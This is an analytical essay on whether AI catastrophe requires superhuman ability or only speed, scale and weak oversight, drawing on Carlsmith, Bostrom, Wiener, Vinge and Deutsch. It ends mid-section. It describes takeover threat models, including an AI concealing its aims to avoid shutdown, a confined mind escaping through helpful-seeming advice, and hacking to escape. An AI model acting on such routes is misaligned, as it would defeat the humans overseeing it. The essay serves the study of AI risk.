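# Does the case for AI catastrophe need superhuman abilities, or only speed, scale and weak oversight?

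## The argument that AI could cause catastrophe, and its two versions

Some AI researchers, philosophers and heads of AI companies believe that AI could kill everyone, or leave humanity alive but permanently unable to shape its own future. In 2023, hundreds of scientists and industry figures signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to a September 2026 Gulf News article. Others think the fear is overblown. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, said in the same article that putting a percentage on the chance of doom is unscientific and that people can still manage the situation.

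The argument that AI could cause catastrophe has two versions. In the *ability argument*, the danger is that AI can do things people cannot. In the *scale argument*, AI needs only the abilities people have, because it uses them faster, in greater numbers and with less oversight. Oversight here means people's ability to see what a system does, judge it and stop it.

People who warn about AI often use both versions of the argument at once. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the Gulf News article that an out-of-control system could spread new pathogens or talk people into nuclear war, which a hostile group of humans might also attempt. He added that it could act in ways beyond our understanding, and that chimpanzees could not list the ways humans might wipe them out. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an essay from the careers-advice organisation 80,000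 Hours, also combines the two versions. Its main case concerns systems that only match people at the most valuable mental work, but that their owners could copy in great numbers and run fast. It also suggests that AI might one day do work as far beyond human abilities as calculus is beyond a chimpanzee's. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks public arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records some speakers' fear of alien minds with goals and methods outside human imagination, as well as the fear that many human-like systems could be joined into composites that nobody can predict or control.

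The difference matters because a good objection to one version may not apply to the other. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) is a critique of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) concerns systems that greatly outperform people across nearly all intellectual work. In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", which is roughly how hard further improvement is. If recalcitrance is low, a system that works on improving itself speeds up its own growth. The critique focuses on recalcitrance and on the intermediate goals such a system would adopt. Even if its objection to rapid growth is entirely correct, companies could still run millions of systems that each work about as well as a skilled person at a computer, and slow growth in intelligence would not make those systems safe.

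### The shared premises

With the detail removed, both versions have the same skeleton:

1. *Aims.* AI systems act on aims that people did not intend.
2. *Power.* The systems, together, have enough power to prevail if people oppose them.
3. *Correction.* People do not notice the problem, or do not correct it, in time.
4. *Conclusion.* Catastrophe follows.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives a much fuller statement of the argument in six premises, each conditional on the ones before it: (1) by 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what gaining power over people would bring them; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that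 would but still look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power in this way with high impact, defined as more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered; and (6) this is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

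The two versions part company over power and correction:

| Premise | Ability argument | Scale argument |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Power | Systems do things that people cannot do or defend against | Very many systems, each about as able as a skilled person, outwork and outpace people |
| Correction | Systems outwit their overseers, or act in ways people cannot grasp | People could grasp and stop each action, but there are too many actions and too little time |

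For the power row of the scale argument, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has estimated how many human-level systems could run at once.

Carlsmith's threshold for capability doesn't fit neatly into either version of the argument. A system meets it by outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. Carlsmith explicitly says that this requires neither "human-level AI" nor superintelligence, and allows that the system may consist of many smaller ones working together. Beating the best individual hacker also takes much less ability than doing something that no team of hackers could do. So a reader can accept all six premises without choosing between the ability argument and the scale argument.

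Both versions need the aims premise, which philosophers dispute. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the view that agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power if they are rational about means, since power helps with nearly any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that a leading theorem in this area defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and that an agent could seek that kind of power out of a selfless desire to benefit humanity. If the critics are right, both versions are weakened equally. The dispute therefore cannot settle whether catastrophe requires superhuman abilities, so the comparison of the two versions assumes misaligned aims throughout.

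### Necessary and sufficient premises

A premise is *sufficient* for a conclusion if its truth establishes the conclusion, and *necessary* if the conclusion cannot be true without it. Fire is sufficient to destroy a house but not necessary, because a flood can also destroy it. Proving that a house cannot burn therefore does not prove that it cannot be destroyed.

Let A stand for "AI gains abilities that people lack, and catastrophe follows from them", and S for "AI reaches great numbers and speed with weak oversight, and catastrophe follows from that". The chance that at least one of them comes true is

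P(A or S) = P(A) + P(S) − P(A and S).

If, to use made-up figures, the catastrophes described by the two versions each had a 10% chance of happening and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 10% + 10% − 1% = 19%. Completely refuting one version would still leave a 10% chance, so a critic who wants to dismiss the danger has to deal with both.

A and S are not fully independent. Both rely on the aims premise, so evidence that developers can reliably give systems the aims they want would weaken both. Large numbers of human-level systems could also do the research that produces more capable ones, a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. In that case, the scenario in S would help bring about the one in A. Even so, a critic who has answered only A still has to answer S.

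Even if catastrophe does not require superintelligence, it does not follow that less capable AI would be sufficient to cause one. Carlsmith deliberately set a low capability threshold, which includes some systems that might not be very threatening even in aggregate, and he doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. In the preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) respond to the objection that catastrophe requires superintelligence by arguing that specialised skill, wide deployment, access to important systems and human dependence can all make AI consequential without it. They concede that this does not prove that moderately capable systems could bring about an existential outcome. Showing that would require describing a credible path to a permanent loss and explaining why safeguards and recovery would fail along the way.

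Some sceptics accept part of the scale argument, that AI can pose serious risks without superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the Argument from Human Frailty, on which present and near-future AI poses serious risks only in combination with human limitations such as credulity and poor decisions. Its proponents conclude that serious but non-existential harm is more likely than existential harm, and that speculative takeovers deserve less attention. Defenders of the scale argument start from much the same observation but reach the opposite conclusion. The two sides disagree about how much harm ordinary abilities can do once there are enough systems, running fast enough, with few people able to check them.

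### Extinction, takeover and gradual disempowerment

"Catastrophe" covers several outcomes, and an argument that supports one of them may not support the rest.

*Extinction* means that no humans are left alive. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish it from even the worst disasters, because people live in scattered places under different conditions and some may adapt. A financial collapse or regional war caused by AI would not by itself lead to extinction.

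*Takeover* is the event in which AI systems gain control of the world against human resistance. Afterwards, they might kill everyone, or they might leave people alive with no say over anything important.

*Disempowerment* means that people permanently lose the ability to shape their future, whether or not they survive. A takeover would be one way this could happen. *Gradual disempowerment* is another. Without any battle, people hand one decision after another to AI systems, come to depend on them, and at some point can no longer take the decisions back. They might be healthy and rich the whole time. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that handing over decisions is not enough to disempower people, because they keep their power as long as they can replace the systems and revise the arrangement.

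A person can be disempowered without losing everything. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three notions of disempowerment that these arguments might use, and who thinks that many senses of the word could fall well short of existential catastrophe. Carlsmith therefore seems right to make the step from disempowerment to catastrophe a separate premise.

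### Wiener's slow overseers

Both versions are older than modern AI. An early form of the scale argument comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture printed in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them, and that people can therefore always step in and change a machine's course. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

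Wiener conceded to his opponents that it may be impossible, in principle, to build a machine that people will never understand. But that understanding may come only after the machine has finished acting, just as a driver who understands cars well can still see a wall too late to avoid hitting it.

Wiener explained the problem in terms of feedback: to prevent a disaster, people need both a way to change the machine's course and enough information to know when to use it. He compared people who lack that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. When a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In his example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock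 of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

None of this involves a superior intellect. Wiener says that machines often outdo people at tasks through speed and precision even where they do not transcend human intelligence, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. His machines also do not resist anyone, so they are a useful test of a doubt Carlsmith raises. Carlsmith finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and contain an AI system that was not seeking power. Wiener would answer that people are slow. It is much less clear whether that slowness could let a disaster grow to the size Carlsmith has in mind, since the bottles in Wiener's example bankrupt only one owner.

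Wiener's only example in which a nation's survival is at stake is what he called push-button war. There can be no training data from real nuclear wars, so engineers would have to train a learning machine on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a policy that wins under those rules but destroys the country. The machine needs no extraordinary talent in this example, because people have already met the power premise by connecting it to the weapons.

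Wiener worried about machines' ability as well as their scale. He compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves, who must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. As machines grew more capable, he thought, the "dominance of the machine" that the Victorian writer Samuel Butler had foreseen would come nearer.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The ability argument has an equally clear early source in the work of the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and defines it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would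 fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument offers no assurance of safety without that proviso, but organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* prints the sentence without it. Wiener's overseers could work out what was wrong if they had more time. Extra time may not help Good's overseers, because they have to ask the machine how to control it and depend on its willingness to explain. The later machines, designed by other machines, would use principles that Good declined even to guess at.

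Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that an intelligence explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

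Good also hoped that speed and scale would produce a better mind. He expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain does, but thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably also have to be "ultraparallel", doing a vast number of operations at once.

Good's definition is weaker than it sounds, because he compared the machine only with individual people, however clever. A laboratory or an army can do many things that no individual can, and a scientific tradition can spend a century on a problem. A machine could therefore meet Good's definition and still do nothing that a large enough group of people could not do with enough time.

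## What it means for an ability to be beyond human reach

Whether the ability argument applies to a system depends on what people can do, which depends on how many there are, how skilled they are and how much time they have.

### Four baselines

A machine is superhuman relative to some human baseline, and it helps to distinguish four: one ordinary person, the best expert, a large organisation with a deadline, and humanity with unlimited time.

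A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic compared with an ordinary person. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was superhuman at chess compared with the best expert, since it beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world, in 1997. The philosopher Larrey (2017), in *Would Super-Human Machine Intelligence Really Be Super-Human?*, objects that this was no sign of superhuman intelligence, because Deep Blue was simply better at playing chess. Suppose a program could find a hole in a bank's software in an hour, while the bank's whole security department would need a month. That program is superhuman compared with an organisation that has a day to respond.

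People could do all of this with unlimited time. They could read the bank's software line by line, and they could have played Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program with pencil and paper, although the game would have lasted far beyond Kasparov's lifetime. An ability is *beyond human reach* only if no group of people could match it even with ample time and ordinary tools.

Allowing people unlimited time puts much more within their reach, because they can use it to invent things. Nobody in 1800 could have photographed the far side of the Moon, but by 1959 people had built the rockets and cameras to do it. On a related point, Carlsmith finds it unclear exactly how to understand the idea of a superintelligence that outdoes all of human civilisation, and he notes that civilisation's own abilities change over time.

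Most definitions use an easier baseline or leave it unspecified. Good compared his ultraintelligent machine with individual people, and Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared superintelligence with the best human brains. In his 2014 definition, Bostrom refers to humans without saying which ones or how many. "Human-level AI" is also ambiguous. Carlsmith lists three uses: a system that is in some generic sense as intelligent as a human; a system that can do anything a particular human can do, whether that human is average or the best; and automation so complete that machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers.

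Carlsmith's own condition is narrower. It requires a system to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that bring power, so the system can be bad at everything else. He adds that it should be able to automate those tasks almost fully, so a tool that merely helps a good hacker would not qualify. He admits that the standard is imprecise, partly because how much power a skill brings can change greatly as society and technology change. For example, if every bank had an AI system defending it, outperforming the best human hacker might bring very little power.

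The condition compares AI with individual humans, although Carlsmith acknowledges that the most powerful human actors are groups with technology, such as countries and corporations. He points out that AI systems can also form groups and use technology. In his view, corporations outperform individuals mainly at tasks that many people can work on in parallel, and the abilities of their human members still limit them. An organisation made up entirely of AI systems would not have that limit.

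*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces Carlsmith's condition with the weaker one that some systems will be able to perform many important tasks at or above human level. A system that only matched human ability would meet this condition without being superhuman by any of the four baselines. Any danger from it would have to come from numbers, speed or weak oversight.

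### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three ways a mind could greatly outperform people. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them.

*Speed superintelligence* is the same mind run faster. Bostrom's example, which Larrey quotes, is a computer emulation of a whole human brain. At 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, because four hours would give it about four and a half years of thinking. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

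*Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that work together. It is especially good at tasks that divide into parts, and its builders can improve it by adding more minds or organising them better. Bostrom requires its overall performance to vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. This standard is much higher than outperforming a single person, which would already make every large company a collective superintelligence.

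Quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice. It need not be faster than people, or better at the things they can already do. *Quality superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo, defines it as at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom illustrates the idea with the gap between humans and other animals, and with people who lack one particular mental capacity. Some people, for example, cannot recognise a simple tune, even if it is played to them for longer.

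Critics doubt that speed alone makes a mind superintelligent. Larrey argues that a fast emulation might only simulate understanding. He relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions by following rule-books, and people outside wrongly conclude that he understands Chinese. Larrey may be right about understanding, but the danger depends on what a system can do. If an emulation writes a thesis on how to build a weapon, whether the weapon works doesn't depend on whether the emulation understood the thesis. Larrey himself accepts that machines are already better than people at many cognitive functions.

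In a Gresham College lecture, Wilks (2019) finds it hard to relate speed to any advance in intelligence, because enough parallelism can always supply more raw speed. That is true only of work that can be divided into parts, not of work in which each step needs the result of the one before, which is why *Superintelligence 5* treats speed and numbers differently. A collective needs divisible tasks, loses more effort to communication, and cannot complete a single unit of work as quickly as a fast mind can. In the guide's example, someone working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. A group has the advantage that its members bring different knowledge and approaches, but a single fast mind could also try several approaches in turn.

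The three forms are therefore good at different tasks. In Bostrom's terms, they differ in *direct reach*, which is what a system can do as it is. He claims that they have the same *indirect reach*, which also includes what a system could do after building something better. A very fast mind could study how minds work and design one of higher quality. A large enough collective could do the same, and a quality superintelligence could design faster hardware or copy itself.

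If Bostrom is right, a critic who accepts that AI will be fast or numerous can argue that quality superintelligence will come later, but cannot rule it out. Indirect reach ignores how much later. It also applies to humanity, which is a collective of minds too. If people can build a superintelligence at all, then humanity's indirect reach is as wide as the superintelligence's, and by this measure nothing is beyond human reach. That would not help people in a conflict with a superintelligence, where what matters is what each side can do in the time available.

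### Weak and strong superhumanity

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) drew a simpler distinction two decades before Bostrom's book. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind equivalent to a human one but much faster. *Strong superhumanity* is more than a faster human mind, although Vinge found it hard to say precisely what it would be like.

Vinge introduced weak superhumanity in reply to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally bring about an escape. Ten years of plotting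 would take about five minutes of the masters' time. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 50,000 years of thought.

The prisoner never has an idea that the masters could not have had, so this is a scale argument. The prisoner can win through speed only if the masters feel some pressure to act quickly. Otherwise, they could spend a year checking any advice before acting on it, and the prisoner would have to wait.

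To illustrate strong superhumanity, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would ever arrive at a human insight. He implied that it would not, though he allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result. He thought most speculation about superintelligence concerned the weak kind, and that thinking about the strong kind would give better guesses about the future. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech or writing allows, and thought they might copy and merge pieces of themselves.

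Vinge's weak superhumanity is the same idea as Bostrom's speed superintelligence. His strong superhumanity matches Bostrom's quality superintelligence less closely, because Vinge thought a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a society of smaller minds, some of them very competent. Many of those smaller minds might then not be far above human level, even though the whole is.

The dog example also shows a limit to Bostrom's claim about indirect reach. A fast dog would not design a better dog, however long it had. Speed and numbers lead to higher quality only if the minds can do the research, as human minds can. It is an open question whether there is another threshold above humans, so that some other mind could be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs.

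### The universality objection

Some people argue that no AI ability can be beyond human reach, because every program consists of very simple steps, such as reading a symbol, changing it and moving on to the next. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out each of these steps, and can therefore compute by hand anything that an AI system can compute.

If a system needs 100 billion steps of arithmetic to produce one word, a person doing one step per second without sleeping would need more than 3,000 years to produce the same word.

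David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, makes a more ambitious claim, that people can also *understand* anything that any mind can understand. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the main passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. In it he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, they can make up for it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If they lack something that no such aid could supply, then part of the world cannot be explained, and Deutsch regards that as an appeal to the supernatural. He concludes that people are universal explainers, and he guesses that any true AI would be one too.

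Few people would dispute what Deutsch says about speed and memory. The other half of the dilemma is weaker, because something that people can never explain might still have an explanation that another mind could grasp. Deutsch dismisses this possibility as no better than believing in the myths of Persephone. He is right that nobody has evidence for a realm that only superhumans can explain. But people would have great difficulty finding such evidence even if the realm existed because, as one participant in the discussion points out, humans cannot think of something that is beyond human thought.

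In *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch repeated the hardware half of his case, arguing that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, people can use the same technology to think just as fast. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. His doubt matters for the question of catastrophe because people would need the upgrade before any conflict with the faster machine began. The definition of "beyond human reach" allows only ordinary tools because, if people could use any technology, they could use the AI system itself, and "people can do whatever AI can do" would be trivially true.

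Patel also pointed to the differences between people. In one survey, between 21% and 24% of American adults could not do basic tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether they too could come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, such differences lie in people's mental software. He compared these adults to an acquaintance who will never speak Mandarin because he will never want to enough to learn it. In a later essay, Patel argued that the hypothesis fails because it cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid. If the ability to explain things does come in degrees, there may well be degrees above the human level.

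Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons, which is close to Vinge's remark about rewiring the dog. Both therefore think that people differ from animals in how their minds are organised, and that speed has little to do with it. They disagree about whether a better organisation than the human one is possible. Deutsch thinks universality arrives in a single jump, which humans have already made.

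Participants in the online discussion object that there is no such jump, because human memory is finite, which limits the theories a mind can entertain. Others object that computing something is different from understanding it. One of them imagines explaining to his kindergarten self how group theory, a branch of mathematics, applies to the physics of semiconductors. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols, but he wouldn't know why he was doing it and couldn't work out the rules again if he forgot them. The child and the paper together would understand the theory, if anything did. Like the child, or the man in Searle's room, a person who executed an AI system's program by hand would get the system's answers without learning why they were right.

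So people's ability to carry out any computation does not prove that they could understand or judge what an AI system is doing. To show that, Deutsch needs his further claim about explanation, which is a conjecture. If he is entirely right, AI can differ from people only in speed and memory, which would weaken the strict form of the ability argument but not the scale argument.

### A task of 10,000 expert-years

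Deutsch conceded to Patel that "any" computation does not literally mean any. His example was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Some versions of it, he said, would take people longer than the age of the universe. With 22 cities, a person who checked one route per second would need about 800 billion years to check them all. A cleverer method would greatly shorten the work, so better ideas can sometimes make up for a lack of speed.

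A less extreme example shows how much time matters when no step is difficult. A project such as designing a complicated new technology might take 10,000 expert-years of work. Five of those years might be steps that each have to wait for the one before, while the other 9,995 could be divided among however many workers are available and done alongside that sequence.

Let W be the total work in expert-years, s the part that has to happen in sequence, n the number of workers, and v their speed as a multiple of an expert's. With many workers, the time the project takes is roughly

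T = max( s / v , (W − s) / (n × v) ).

Extra workers shrink only the second term, while extra speed shrinks both.

| Workers | Divisible work | Sequence | Project finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 experts | about 10 years | 5 years | about 10 years |
| 1,000,000 experts | under 4 days | 5 years | 5 years |
| 100,000 copies at human speed | about 5 weeks | 5 years | 5 years |
| 100,000 copies at 50 times human speed | about 17.5 hours | about 5 weeks | about 5 weeks |

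A single trained person could do any step in this project, and a thousand experts could complete it in about ten years. But no group of people could complete it within three months, however much money they had. Hiring 40,000 experts would get the divisible work done in time, but the steps that must be done in order would still take five years. The AI copies need both their numbers and their speed to finish in time, because 100,000 copies at human speed would also take five years, and one copy at 50 times human speed would take 200 years.

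The fast copies are therefore superhuman by three of the four baselines. They outdo an ordinary person, the best expert, and any organisation with a three-month deadline, but humanity with unlimited time can match them.

The figures assume that the copies are as skilled as the experts, waste no work, and never have to wait for physical processes such as long experiments. But the copies could waste 98% of their divisible work and still finish at the same time, because the sequence takes five weeks regardless.

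Much larger losses are conceivable. One reader in the discussion below *Superintelligence 5* claims that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, because scientific communities cannot absorb most of what their members produce. Another replies that earlier scientists took the easy discoveries. If a thousandfold loss were due entirely to the growing number of scientists, and the copies suffered it in full, their divisible work would take two years and they would miss the three-month deadline. They would still finish well before any human team, because the human sequence takes five years.

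People might also find a method with a shorter sequence, but the copies could look for one too, 50 times as fast.

### When the work outlasts a lifetime

A project that takes 10,000 expert-years can still be within human reach, because people can divide the work. If the steps must be done in order, people can often finish by handing the work on to the next generation. For example, they can finish a 500-year sequence if each generation can learn in 20 years what its predecessors found out.

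Passing work on to successors fails if the learning each person must do takes longer than a lifetime. Suppose a human mind could reach an idea only after 150 years of continuous study that could not be shortened or divided among people. No person would live long enough to have the idea, and successors wouldn't reach it either, because each would have to start again. A mind of exactly human quality running at 50 times human speed could have it in three years. Speed alone would then produce an ability beyond human reach in the strict sense.

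How often this could happen is uncertain. People are good at turning their ancestors' hard-won discoveries into material a student can learn in a term. Extra years may also stop helping at some point. Vinge thought that after a few thousand years, a mind whose capacity never grew would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person.

### Where the distinction holds and where it collapses

An ability is beyond human reach if it includes a step that no human mind can complete, as with the 150-year idea. The step might involve a concept that nobody could grasp in a lifetime, or a judgement that requires holding more in mind at once than any brain can. Deutsch's argument is a reason to doubt that there are many such steps, though it does not rule them out. Adding more people, or giving them a few more years, would not get them past such a step.

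Slowing the copies down would help with the 10,000 expert-years. If a government forced them to run at human speed, their project would take five years instead of five weeks, and people could use that time to inspect the work, since they could follow every step of it. Slowing down a quality superintelligence would only delay the point at which people could no longer follow what it was doing.

The distinction between working faster than people and doing something people could never understand stops mattering when people face a deadline they cannot move. Suppose the AI copies develop a weapon in five weeks, and people need five years to develop a defence against it. The defenders will lose just as surely as if the weapon relied on a principle no human could understand.

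## The argument from abilities that humans lack

The ability argument concerns skills that bring power over people, such as strategy, scientific research, persuasion and hacking. The claim is that a system far better than people at these skills would find a way to take control that people could not foresee or block. Other superhuman abilities may pose no threat, as with a machine that only proves theorems no mathematician could follow.

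Its defenders rarely set it out as a proof. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard version with explicit premises and a conclusion, the reply in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* was that people who expect catastrophe rely on many separate pieces of evidence, which carry different weight for each of them. Still, most versions fit a reconstruction in five steps:

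1. *Superiority.* Someone builds a system that is far better than people at the skills that bring power.
2. *Aims.* The system is misaligned, and people's control of the world gets in its way.
3. *Route.* From where the system starts, there is at least one way to gain control.
4. *Surprise.* The system can find such a way, and people cannot work out beforehand which one it will take.
5. *Execution.* People fail to stop it, because they notice too late or have no effective response.

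If all five hold, the system takes over. Surprise does not guarantee execution, because a defence can work against a plan that nobody guessed. For example, a hospital that keeps its equipment off the internet is safe from online attacks its staff have never heard of. The route step is mainly a claim about the world, because even a very clever system cannot find a way to gain control if none exists from where it starts.

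### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

Bostrom gives a detailed account of how superior skills could add up to control. He doesn't rely on a general measure of intelligence. A chapter summary on a reading blog, *Superintelligence* (2020), repeats his example of an AI with an IQ of 6,455. That score would tell people very little, because the system might only be a set of special-purpose programs that are extremely good at IQ tests. Bostrom instead asks which tasks a system can do, and picks out six that would help it gain control. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same online reading group as the guide to his three forms of superintelligence, lists them:

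| Superpower | What a system could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Achieve distant goals and overcome opposition |
| Social manipulation | Win support, steer people's decisions, talk its way out of human control |
| Hacking | Steal computing power, money and infrastructure, or escape |
| Technology research | Create weapons, surveillance systems and space transport |
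| Economic productivity | Earn money to pay for everything else |

People already use all six of the skills that Bostrom lists as possible superpowers. He calls a skill a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. Carlsmith sets a far lower threshold, which a program would meet by beating the best human hacker. To have Bostrom's hacking superpower, it would have to beat all the world's security staff and their software combined.

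A system would not need all six at the start, because it could use one to acquire others. For example, a system that was good at AI research but hopeless with people could design better social skills for itself. This is why Bostrom puts even empathy and political acumen within its indirect reach. His takeover scenario has four phases:

1. *Pre-criticality.* Researchers build a "seed AI", which depends on them at first but becomes more and more useful for improving itself.
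2. *Recursive self-improvement.* The system takes over most of the work of improving itself. An intelligence explosion follows, in which it may develop any superpowers it lacks.
3. *Covert preparation.* It makes a robust long-term plan, hides its aims so that nobody shuts it down, and escapes from human control if it needs to.
4. *Overt implementation.* It has become too strong to need secrecy and carries out the plan, perhaps starting by killing the people who could oppose it.

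The argument depends mostly on the self-improvement phase. People already prepare covertly, as when spies and embezzlers hide their aims from their employers for years. If self-improvement stalled at roughly the human level, the system would start the last phase without any superpowers and would have to win through numbers or speed.

Bostrom also describes a "wise singleton", a patient, internally coordinated actor that is careful about existential risks and has no opponents. He thinks human intelligence would be enough for such an actor to take over much of the accessible universe. If he is right, resistance from other people is mainly what prevents any person or group from taking over the world. Superhuman ability is one way to overcome that resistance, but large numbers might be another.

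Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence would probably rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its goals, and that people can infer this "without knowing anything about the detailed means" it would adopt. He assumes that the system has no intellectual peers and that people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. The first assumption could easily fail. If several companies reach similar abilities within a few months of each other, a system that outclasses every human might still face rivals, although the rivals might also join it.

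### The chess player

Defenders of the ability argument often support this kind of inference with an example from chess. The program Stockfish can beat Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest human players in history. A spectator can be confident that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. Anyone who could reliably predict them could play just as well.

People who fear AI are often asked to explain exactly how it would win. The chess comparison is a reply to this demand. Carlsen's fans cannot explain how Stockfish will beat him, but that gives them no reason to bet on him. Similarly, failing to think of a way AI could win is weak evidence that no such way exists.

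But the spectator's confidence comes from a long record of games between people and programs, and there is no such record of AI systems trying to conquer the world. Chess players also start with equal armies. If Stockfish had only a king against a full set of pieces, a competent club player would beat it every time. The analogy doesn't show whether an AI system that starts with an internet connection and some stolen money would be in Stockfish's usual position or that of the lone king.

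Chess also has fixed rules that a losing player cannot change, and both players can see the whole position. People who are losing to an AI system could change the rules. One participant in the discussion below *Superintelligence 8* imagines an AI that can only trade shares, but does it so well that it acquires a large part of the world's wealth. Another replies that people would close the stock markets and make buyers sign paper contracts in person.

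The lack of fixed rules outside chess could also help the machine, since it could bribe officials or use a method nobody knew was possible, such as exploiting a hidden flaw in widely used software. Whether people or the machine would benefit more depends on facts about software, biology and politics, which we can't learn from chess.

### Chimpanzees and gorillas

Russell's comparison with chimpanzees comes from the real world, where there are no rules. Gulf News reported his example of an action beyond human understanding, in which a future system might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. He stressed that such fears do not concern current systems. Bostrom uses gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Both comparisons show that one species can lose control of its future to another without understanding how. Chimpanzees, for example, could not have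 foreseen the rifle even if they had seen every Stone Age weapon.

It is much less clear that people dominate chimpanzees because each person is cleverer. A person alone in a forest, without tools or knowledge learned from others, would not dominate anything. One participant in the discussion below *Superintelligence 8* claims that people 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to modern people with the internet, and that culture accounts for the rise since then. Another objects that Palaeolithic people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Even if the objection is right, much of human power comes from many people passing on what they learn. The chimpanzee comparison therefore supports the scale argument at least as well as the ability argument.

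*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that greater intelligence always brings greater power. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not able to control them as a result.

Chimpanzees also did not build humans, and never had a chance to test them or switch them off. Bostrom's publisher makes the same point in describing the book, saying that people get to make the first move. Russell's comparison describes what life might be like for people after a superintelligence exists, but we can learn little from it about whether they could have prevented that situation.

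### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example

Some defenders of the ability argument do describe how an AI could defeat humanity. The best-known example is in *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. He claimed that a sufficiently powerful mind with a modest connection to the outside world would have little difficulty gaining overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure.

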